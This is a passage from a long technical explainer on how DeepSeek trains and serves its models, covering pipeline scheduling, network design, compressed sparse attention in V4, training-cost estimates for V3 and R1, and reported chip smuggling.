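DualPipe's disadvantage is that the cluster stores every parameter twice, because each chip works on two stages of the model, one for each direction. Qi and colleagues, of Sea AI Lab in Singapore, noticed that the schedule consists of two mirror-image halves and that one half is enough. In their cut-in-half schedule, each chip holds one early stage and one late stage, and a microbatch travels through all the chips and back. The chips store each parameter once but stay idle for slightly longer. They also exchange twice as much data between stages, though this traffic is small compared with the expert traffic. According to Qi and colleagues, DeepSeek adopted their idea and published it as DualPipeV.

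Memory has limited the use of DualPipe elsewhere, and is why the Shenzhen engineers rejected it when they fine-tuned V4-Pro. Software is another obstacle. According to the University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026), widely used training programs such as Megatron, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan do not give developers enough control over the order of operations on each chip, so anyone who wants a schedule like DualPipe has to alter the program itself. The university's researchers built Piper to make such schedules easier to write, and it includes DualPipeV. DeepSeek used an adjusted DualPipe for V4, whose wider connections between layers send more data from stage to stage.

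DualPipe would help train any mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread over several servers, including one trained on H100s. It would help less on Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where all of a layer's experts can share one fast network. The export controls made DualPipe more important to DeepSeek, because a company that avoids tensor parallelism needs a more efficient pipeline.

### Cores set aside for communication

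To move data from InfiniBand to NVLink, some part of the chip has to receive each token, forward it to the right neighbours, add up the experts' results and convert the numbers between formats. The H800 has no separate processor for this, so DeepSeek assigned the work to 20 of the chip's 132 compute blocks, or 15%, leaving 112 for the model's calculations.

All 132 blocks share a cache, and heavy communication could push out data that the other blocks need. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote parts of the communication code in PTX, a low-level language that gives more control over the chip than ordinary CUDA. They also tuned the size of the pieces of data they sent. DeepSeek reports that this greatly reduced cache use and interference with other blocks, but gives no figures.

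PTX is also Nvidia's language, though press reports in early 2025 described DeepSeek's use of it as bypassing CUDA. CUDA programs are compiled into PTX before they run on the chip. Code written in PTX ties a developer to Nvidia's hardware at least as closely as CUDA does, and it would not run on an Ascend chip.

An H100 cluster would need the same forwarding, since it has the same two kinds of link and also lacks a separate communication processor. Zhao and colleagues consider the reserved blocks wasteful. They ask chipmakers to add a communication processor and to merge the networks inside and between servers, and mention Huawei's UnifiedBus as a new approach to merging them. For inference, DeepSeek has already stopped using compute blocks this way, and the network cards carry the expert traffic directly to its destination.

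### How fast do the links have to be?

For V4, DeepSeek wrote a program that combines an expert layer's calculation and communication. The experts run in small groups, so one group computes while the tokens for the next arrive. DeepSeek tested the program on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascends, and says it runs inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good programs that keep the two steps separate.

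DeepSeek also worked out when links stop being the bottleneck. To process one token, an expert does 6 × h × d operations, where h is the size of the token's vector and d the expert's inner width. The token's journey there and back takes 3 × h bytes, one byte for each number on the way out and two on the way back. The calculation can therefore hide the communication completely if:

C ÷ B ≤ 2 × d

C is the chip's speed in operations per second and B is its link bandwidth in bytes per second. V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so each gigabyte per second of bandwidth supports about 6 trillion operations per second.

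V3's experts are narrower, at 2,048, so they need more bandwidth for the same arithmetic. By this formula, an H800 at its 8-bit peak would need about 480 gigabytes a second, more than twice what its NVLink provides and almost ten times the speed of its network card. An H100's NVLink, at 450 gigabytes a second each way, would come close, but its network card would fall just as far short. V3 could still be trained efficiently because chips run well below their peak, single copies and the four-server limit reduced the traffic, and DualPipe ran communication during the attention calculations as well.

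The formula implies that Huawei's Ascend 950, running at its 8-bit peak, would need only about 160 gigabytes a second to run V4-Pro's experts. If the earlier bandwidth estimates for the Atlas 950 are right, its links should be fast enough as long as a layer's experts stay within one pod of 1,024 chips.

### Eight networks instead of one

Large clusters usually connect their servers through layers of switches. With 64-port switches, two layers can join at most 2,048 chips at full speed. A larger cluster needs a third layer, which costs more and adds delay.

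DeepSeek avoided a third layer of switches by building eight separate networks, which it calls planes. Each server has eight chips and eight network cards, and each card connects to a different plane. Each plane can connect 2,048 cards through two layers of switches, so the eight planes have room for 16,384 chips. To reach a chip on another plane, a chip first passes the data within its server to a chip on that plane. Congestion in one plane does not spread to the others.

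Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network cost $4,390 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. To check whether the planes slowed training, they rewired the cluster as a single network and ran V3 on all 2,048 chips both ways. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with eight planes and 272.5 billion with one network. At that speed, V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 54 days.

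The method is useful on any chip, but it saved DeepSeek little on V3. An ordinary two-layer network costs the same per chip in clusters of up to 2,048 chips, so the method saves money only above that size. DeepSeek had designed the network for a much larger cluster. It ended up with just over two thousand chips because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

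## How did DeepSeek cut the memory and computation needed to run its models?

When a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time reading memory, a different bottleneck from the one in training. DeepSeek has therefore redesigned attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, in almost every model since 2024.

### Why does producing text depend on memory?

In each layer, the model calculates a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To process a new token, it compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token. It then adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The model does this many times in parallel with different vectors, and each parallel calculation is called a head. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them for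 each new token.

The cache saves arithmetic but uses a lot of memory bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues point out that decode multiplies the stored numbers by a single vector, while prefill multiplies them by a whole matrix. In decode, the chip therefore does only a few operations for each number it reads.

Serving many users at once only partly solves this, because each user has a separate cache. The total cache size grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. Prompts in DeepSeek's December traffic on Ascend chips averaged 98,000 tokens.

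Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so they are better suited to running models than to training them. But high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in China. A smaller cache makes the supply go further, because each gigabyte can serve more users and the chip reads less data from memory for each token.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek first reduced memory use with multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in V2 in 2024 and kept in V3. V3 has 128 heads, and storing a separate key and value for each would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Instead, V3 caches one compressed vector of 512 numbers, which all the heads share, and 64 numbers for the token's position. DeepSeek trains the matrix that produces the compressed vector together with the rest of the model, so the model learns what to keep.

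For each token, V3's cache holds 576 two-byte numbers in each of the model's 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes in total. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' figures for three models. The last column assumes that one H100 reads the whole cache at its peak speed of 3.35 terabytes a second.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB | 15.4 ms |
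| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 32.8 GB | 9.8 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 2.1 ms |

A server with eight Ascend 950DTs has 1,152 gigabytes of memory. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would leave about 747 gigabytes for caches. That is room for 14 conversations of 100,000 tokens if each cache is the size of Llama's, or 106 if it is the size of V3's.

Latent attention accounts for only part of the sevenfold gap between V3 and Llama. Llama also saves memory, by sharing one key and one value among each group of 16 heads, which leaves 2,048 numbers per layer. V3 stores 576, or 3.6 times fewer. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from V3 having 61 layers and Llama 126.

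The method also uses more arithmetic to save memory. Because all 128 heads use the same stored vector, V3 does about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads, compared with 16 for Llama. An H100 can do about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so V3's attention keeps both the memory and the arithmetic circuits busy. But V3 does about four times as much attention arithmetic per earlier token in each layer as Llama. With 100,000 earlier tokens, producing one more takes about 1.7 trillion operations for attention and 74 billion for the active parameters.

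### Sparse attention, from V3.2 to V4

Latent attention shrank the cache, but the computation still grew with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, introduced sparse attention to reduce that computation. A small component called the lightning indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the model runs full attention only on the highest-scoring ones.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token. If V3.2's indexer is the same size as V4's, scoring a million earlier tokens for each new token takes about a trillion operations across 61 layers, over 13 times the work for the active parameters. The cache also stays the same size, because a later token might select any entry. In V4, DeepSeek therefore compressed the text before searching it. V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer.

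#### Compressed sparse attention

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a process with four steps:

1. The model merges every four tokens into one stored entry. Each entry is a weighted mix of its own four tokens and the four before them, and the model learns how to set the weights.
2. The indexer scores each entry against the new token.
3. The model selects the highest-scoring entries: 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in the smaller V4-Flash.
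4. The new token attends to the selected entries and to the latest 128 tokens, which the model also keeps uncompressed.

The score of entry s for token t is:

score(t, s) = Σ w(t, h) × max(0, q(t, h) · K(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's 64 heads. K(s) is a short key of 128 numbers for the entry, q(t, h) is the new token's query in head h, and w(t, h) is that head's weight for the token. Each entry serves as both key and value in the full attention step, so the model has to store only one vector for it.

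A token cannot use a compressed entry that contains later tokens. Without the uncompressed window, it could not use the earlier tokens in its own unfinished group of four, and nearby tokens usually matter most.

#### Heavily compressed attention

The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. This leaves so few entries that the model can attend to all of them without an indexer. The table shows what each kind of layer does in V4-Pro with a million-token text.

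| | Compressed sparse attention | Heavily compressed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries stored | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries a new token attends to | 1,024 | all |

A heavily compressed layer uses a coarse summary of the whole text, and a compressed sparse layer uses more detail from a few parts of it.

#### How much V4 saves

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation V3.2 uses for each new token and 10% of the cache. For V4-Flash, it estimates 10% and 7%.

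The published settings support the claim about the cache. Each entry in V4-Pro holds 512 numbers, most stored in 8 bits and the rest in 16, and takes up 576 bytes. The indexer's key adds 64 bytes. About 30 of the 61 layers use compressed sparse attention, so the cache for a million tokens comes to about 5 gigabytes. A conventional Llama-style model with as many layers would need about 250 gigabytes, which matches DeepSeek's statement that V4's cache is about 2% of that of a common design. The 10% figure implies about 50 gigabytes for V3.2. That is less than the 70 gigabytes that V3's 70 kilobytes per token would give, presumably because DeepSeek assumes that V3.2 also stores most of its cache in 8-bit numbers.

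V4-Pro also reads only part of this cache for each token, about 0.6 gigabytes under the same settings, and most of that is the indexer's keys. An Ascend 950DT could read that much in about 0.16 milliseconds.

The computing figure applies only to very long texts. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion, so on a short prompt V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic per token than V3.2. DeepSeek calculated both percentages from the models' designs rather than measuring them on chips.

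### What sparse attention costs

In DeepSeek's tests, V4's ability to find a passage in a long text stays stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declines. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR, a test of picking the right passage from several similar ones, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models generally do worse as texts get longer, and DeepSeek has not published a version of V4 with full attention, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from compression.

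The more definite drawback is irregular memory access. Memory works fastest when a chip reads long, continuous stretches, but the 1,024 selected entries can be scattered anywhere in the cache. This scattered access slowed the Shenzhen engineers' training of V4-Pro on Ascend chips. Compression also complicates training when several chips share one long text, because a group of tokens can straddle the boundary between two chips. Neighbouring chips then have to exchange some tokens before compressing them.

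The cache is also harder to manage. Programs that serve language models usually divide the cache into equal blocks and treat every layer alike. V4's layers store entries that cover 4 or 128 tokens, indexer keys of another size, and a moving window of recent tokens. They also hold tokens uncompressed until there are enough to fill a group. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, had to adopt blocks that suit both compression rates and memory pages of several sizes.

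DeepSeek also saves caches on disk, so a request that starts with the same text as an earlier one can skip most of the prefill. The uncompressed windows would take about eight times as much disk space as the compressed entries. One of DeepSeek's solutions is to save only the compressed entries and rebuild the windows when they are needed. To do this, the model reprocesses only the last 128 tokens for each layer, or about 7,800 tokens in V4-Pro, however long the text is.

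DeepSeek concedes that V4's architecture is "relatively complex". It kept many parts that had already worked to reduce risk, and it plans to simplify the design.

### Moonshot's alternative

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, chose a design with more regular memory access. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined ordinary attention with a linear method called Kimi Delta Attention. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a layer of this kind keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token it reads, instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. The model doesn't have to search this memory for the best entries.

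Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear model uses a fixed-size memory in three of every four attention layers. It keeps full attention in the fourth because a fixed memory cannot hold every detail of a long text. The *Kimi Linear* project page reports that the model ran 3.98 times as fast as full attention on a test with 128,000 tokens of context, and that at a million tokens it produces each token 6.3 times as fast as a model with latent attention. On short texts, the speed was similar.

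Moonshot has since used the method in K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot claims that K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but it attributes the improvement to several changes in the model and its data, so the gain from attention alone is unknown. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that some of the attention layers changed in K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November.

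Kimi Linear probably shrinks the cache less than V4 does. Its remaining full-attention layers use latent attention, so the cache still grows with the text, but at a quarter of the usual rate. If Moonshot stored the cache in the same number formats as DeepSeek, it would average about 160 bytes per token per layer, roughly twice V4-Pro's average. Nobody has published a test of the two designs on the same chips with models of the same size.

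### How link speed caps output speed

Besides memory, traffic to and from the experts can limit a mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could produce text if this traffic were the only delay.

They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to eight routed experts and one shared expert. Its vector has about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over an InfiniBand link with 50 gigabytes a second, the transfers for one layer take:

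(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion = 121 microseconds

To keep the chips busy, DeepSeek alternates two batches so that one computes while the other communicates. This doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. A token takes 14.8 milliseconds to pass through all 61 layers, so each user can receive at most about 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips calculate.

The chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to each other. At that speed the transfers take 6.7 microseconds per layer, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. This figure assumes that computation takes no longer than communication, and Zhao and colleagues stress that they have not tested it. In practice, attention over long texts usually takes longer than the transfers.

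The same formula suggests that Huawei's CloudMatrix could reach about 270 tokens a second, since each die in an Ascend 910C has about 200 gigabytes a second of link bandwidth. But Zuo and colleagues measured only 54 gigabytes a second when 256 dies exchanged tokens, which would lower the limit to about 73 tokens a second. Better communication software could therefore matter more to users than faster links.

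A model can also lower the requirement by sending each token to fewer experts. V4-Pro uses six routed experts per token instead of eight, which would raise the InfiniBand limit from 67 to about 87 tokens a second.

### Guessing the next token

DeepSeek also gets around the limit with multi-token prediction, which can produce more than one token per pass. V3 has an extra single-layer module that guesses the token after the next one, and the full model checks the guess during its next pass. If the guess is right, the pass yields two tokens, and if it is wrong, the model discards it and loses only a little work.

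Because the model checks the guesses, they do not make the answers worse. Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts 80% to 90% of the guesses in real use, which makes output 1.8 times as fast. V4 uses the same method.

The technique works best when a chip has spare computing capacity while it waits for memory. Shan and colleagues found that with large batches, which already keep the chip busy calculating, the extra work can take more time than it saves. The benefit also depends on the text, because some answers are easier to predict. Huawei's engineers therefore publish the time for a whole pass, which users can combine with their own acceptance rate.

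### Other changes in V4

DeepSeek made four other changes in V4 that affect how much memory and computation the model needs. Two reduce the amount needed to run it, and the other two mainly affect training.

#### FP4 weights

V4 stores the parameters of its routed experts in FP4, a 4-bit format. Those experts hold about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, so the format nearly halves the model's size, from 1.6 terabytes in 8-bit numbers to about 0.8. The 8-bit version would need at least 12 Ascend 950DTs to hold it, while six are enough for the version with FP4 experts, before counting the caches.

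Rounding the experts' parameters to FP4 could harm the model, so DeepSeek did it during post-training. It rounded the parameters at every step but kept a 32-bit master copy, which let the model adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek has not published a comparison of the model's quality with and without FP4. The format reduces how much data chips must store and read, but it doesn't speed up multiplication on current chips, which process FP4 parameters with FP8 data no faster than FP8 with FP8.

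DeepSeek found that rounding the indexer's scores from 32 bits to 16 made selecting the best entries twice as fast, and the model still selected 99.7% of the entries it should have.

#### The fused expert kernel

DeepSeek reports that the kernel that combines the experts' calculation and communication makes ordinary inference up to 1.73 times as fast, and work that needs quick responses, such as running AI agents, up to 1.96 times as fast. In theory, the kernel could make V4-Flash's expert layers 1.92 times as fast. Shan and colleagues infer that a simple version must spend nearly half its time on communication. Because the combined kernel uses a chip's arithmetic, memory and links heavily at once, the chip can reach its power limit and slow down.

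#### Hyper-connections

In most language models, each layer adds its result to a single vector that passes through the whole model. V4 carries four such vectors and learns how to mix them at each layer. This gives the model more ways to combine information from different layers, but repeated mixing can make the values in these vectors grow uncontrollably in a deep model.

DeepSeek's "manifold-constrained" version prevents this by requiring the numbers in each mixing table to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1, so mixing can never amplify the signal. The program does this by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek reports that the method adds 6.7% to the time for an overlapping forward and backward pass in training. It hopes the method will produce a better model, but *DeepSeek-V4* does not report the method's effect on quality separately from that of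 the other changes.

#### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer determines how much each parameter changes after a training step. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately, based on its own past changes. Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of V4 and says it makes the model learn faster and more stably, but gives no measurement of either effect.

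Muon is also harder to spread across chips, because it needs a complete matrix, while AdamW can work on pieces of one. DeepSeek had to assign whole matrices to chips, which usually added less than 10% to the memory needed for the matrices outside the experts.

### How fast does V4 run in independent tests?

SemiAnalysis began testing V4-Pro on the day DeepSeek released it. On Nvidia's B200 with vLLM, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second, throughput rose from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. SemiAnalysis counts 2.17 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the data centre, so throughput per chip rose from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens a second. The hardware did not change, so the whole gain came from software, including support for FP4 experts and a version of the fused kernel.

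Nvidia's GB300 rack did best. Shan and colleagues estimate that it produced a million output tokens for $0.156, at 50 tokens a second per user with multi-token prediction. They credit the rack's fast network, which connects 72 chips and can carry all the expert traffic. The B200's fast network connects only eight chips, so more traffic has to cross InfiniBand, the limit that Zhao and colleagues calculated.

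The new design was harder to run on other systems. AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens a second at first, and AMD's engineers needed 26 days to make it more than 100 times as fast, mainly by writing proper kernels for V4's new operations. Nvidia's serving program had a kernel for hyper-connections that worked only with V4-Flash. When Nvidia's engineers removed the check that blocked V4-Pro, the program ran but produced invalid text, and the fault took more than a week to find.

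V4 ran properly on Huawei's chips from the first day. Shan and colleagues contrast this with the launch of V3 and R1, when only Nvidia's software was ready. In a recording of V4-Flash running on 16 Ascend 950DTs, they found that Huawei uses a small general-purpose processor on the chip to plan how the arithmetic circuits will divide up the sparse attention, which avoids a slower trip to the server's main processor. Their analysis gives no speeds for the Ascend, so the best public figures for V4 models on the 950DT are still those DeepSeek released for V4.1 Flash in December.

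The GB300 cost estimate assumes prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At that length, a compressed sparse layer in V4-Pro stores about 2,000 entries and selects half of them, so sparse attention saves much less than it would on a long text. The savings that DeepSeek claims at a million tokens have not yet been independently tested.

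## How much compute did DeepSeek's models take, and what else helped?

DeepSeek says that training V3 cost $5.576 million. That figure counts only the chips used for the final training run, priced at rental rates, but in January 2025 many people took it as the cost of building a model that could compete with the best American ones.

### What the $5.6 million covers

In its report on V3, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800-hours (one chip working for one hour), split into three stages, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour.

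| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablations, trial runs in which developers change one part of a design to see how much it matters. It also leaves out salaries, and the rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek used its own cluster. Buying 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network would add $9 million.

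DeepSeek and its critics disagree less about V3's training cost than the headlines suggested. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called the cited numbers "not yet true", but clarified that this was mostly an objection to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been open about the limits. SemiAnalysis argued that the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total cost, according to heise online. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The range is probably so wide because some estimates include the purchase of chips that DeepSeek also used for other work.

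### Do the hours add up?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at about 250 billion operations per token, including attention:

14.8 trillion × 250 billion = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, that is 386 trillion operations a second for each chip, or about 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. This matches the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues measured on the cluster. If V3 had taken ten times as many hours, its chips would have run at 4% of their peak, which is hard to believe of a team this skilled.

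The check relies on a token count that also comes from DeepSeek, and nobody can work out that count from the model's released parameters.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) avoids the problem by predicting the token count. It uses the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens. The paper's formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 follows the known scaling laws.

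The match is partly luck, because the paper's operation count is 22% lower than the one above but it assumes slower chips, and the two differences largely cancel. The Chinchilla rule also comes from dense models, not mixtures of experts. Applied to V3's 37 billion active parameters, it would give only 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of DeepSeek's number.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, on top of V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, put the cost of this extra step at $294,000, again at $2 an hour. The amount covers three pieces of work:

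- 198 hours on 512 H800s to train R1-Zero, a trial version (about 101,000 chip-hours)
- 5,000 chip-hours to generate training examples
- 80 hours on 512 H800s to train R1 itself (about 41,000 chip-hours)

TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* mentions only the last 80 hours of training, which would cost $82,000. The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3 and of early experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100.

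R1 learned mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual algorithm, PPO, also trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, drops the second model and compares the answers to one question with each other:

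advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a test on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on maths problems. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less memory, computation and tuning.

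### V4-Pro and the American models

DeepSeek used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train V4-Pro, assuming six operations per active parameter per token and not counting attention. That is about three times V3's total by the same rule. At the speed V3's chips achieved, the run would have taken 7 million H800-hours, or 142 days on V3's cluster, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones.

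The table compares these totals with those of American models. OpenAI and xAI have not published their totals, so the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's figures |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | about 1 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek's figures, without attention |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Meta's token count, Zhao and colleagues' operations per token |
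| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate, including post-training |

On these numbers, V4-Pro took about half as much compute as GPT-4, a model three years older, and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. The second comparison exaggerates the gap because V4-Pro's total excludes post-training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, that stage involved training a specialist model for each field, such as maths or coding, and then training one model to imitate them all.

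Willison points out in *DeepSeek v3* that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. V3's mixture-of-experts design explains most of that gap, since Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token. The rest comes from V3's chips doing about 17% more work per hour than Llama's.

### Did V3 beat the trend?

Developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of performance, so a low-compute model at the end of 2024 was not surprising in itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is roughly a threefold reduction each year.

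Whether V3 beat this rate depends on which model it is compared with. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used 5.7 times less compute, while the trend predicts 6.8 times less. But V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so it probably did a little better than the trend. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 beat the trend by much more. It used a tenth of the compute after only five months, when the trend predicts a saving of about a third. That comparison favors V3, though, because Meta chose a dense design for stable training when mixture-of-experts designs that needed less compute already existed.

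Some estimates of the trend are much steeper. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the compute needed to catch up with an existing level of capability had fallen by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. His figure includes gains from post-training, which Epoch AI's does not, and he warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. At a factor of 16 a year, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should take 128 times less compute, so V3 would have had to be far more capable than GPT-4 to fit the trend.

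Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was on trend. He estimated that the cost of a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, so a model of equal quality should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training cost, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes him as therefore calling a cost about eight times lower "totally normal".

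Whether V3 cost less than the trend predicts depends on Amodei's assumption that it was worse than Sonnet by a factor of two. He said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $40 million, the trend price for an equally good model would be $10 million to $13 million, about twice V3's $5.6 million. If V3 was worse by a factor of two, the trend price falls to between $5 million and $6.7 million, a range that includes V3's cost. Willison thought V3 benchmarked comparably to Sonnet, while Amodei said Sonnet was notably ahead in many tests, some of them internal to Anthropic. Amodei was also arguing for tighter export controls on a competitor's country, and outsiders cannot check his cost figure.

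*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) instead treats V3 as evidence that better algorithms could keep improving models even if compute stopped growing, and that export controls cannot completely stop China from developing models near the frontier. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare V3 with different models. V3 was far more efficient than the best open American model, which supports the claim about algorithms. Amodei compared it with closed models, whose developers were also becoming more efficient. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek was far ahead of those developers, and the rough comparison with GPT-4 suggests that it was not.

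### How many Nvidia chips does DeepSeek have?

V3's training hours cover one cluster, and DeepSeek has other chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls. DeepSeek's engineers described that cluster in a 2024 paper, although TechSpot says the company first acknowledged owning A100s in the 2025 paper on R1. According to The Decoder, Nvidia has confirmed that it delivered the H800s used for R1 before US restrictions took effect.

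Estimates of the total are harder to check. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis said it believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up much of the rest. It published no records to support the count. Amodei took the reported 50,000 to be a mix of chips bought before the bans, chips that were still legal to sell, and perhaps some from unofficial channels, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, which it could not legally have bought. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

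A fleet of 50,000 chips would be consistent with V3's reported hours. Running all year, it would supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3 took 0.6% of that. With that many chips, DeepSeek could try out far more ideas before the final run than a company with 2,048, and the $5.6 million excludes the cost of that research.

DeepSeek has nevertheless been short of compute. Since mid-November 2026 it has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read because it was moving chips to training, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. DeepSeek would have less need for such limits if it had a large hidden stock of chips, but the limits do not rule one out.

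### Are some of the chips smuggled?

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Blackwell chips. According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), the allegation is that "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, which could legally buy the chips, ordered them, and that smugglers then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China disguised as other goods. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of this and called it "far-fetched", but added that it follows up any tip. PhoneArena says DeepSeek denies using the chips and claims to train on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, but the article gives no source for the denial.

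The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, but the results were not good enough and it turned to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some training tasks, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. In February 2026, a Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model, but would not say how it had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

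The alleged number of chips is plausible. If they were as fast as the chips Reflection used, 2,300 Blackwells could have pre-trained V4-Pro in 103 days at the 21% of peak performance that Reflection reached, or in 56 days at V3's 39%. But all three accounts rely on unnamed people and may share sources, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

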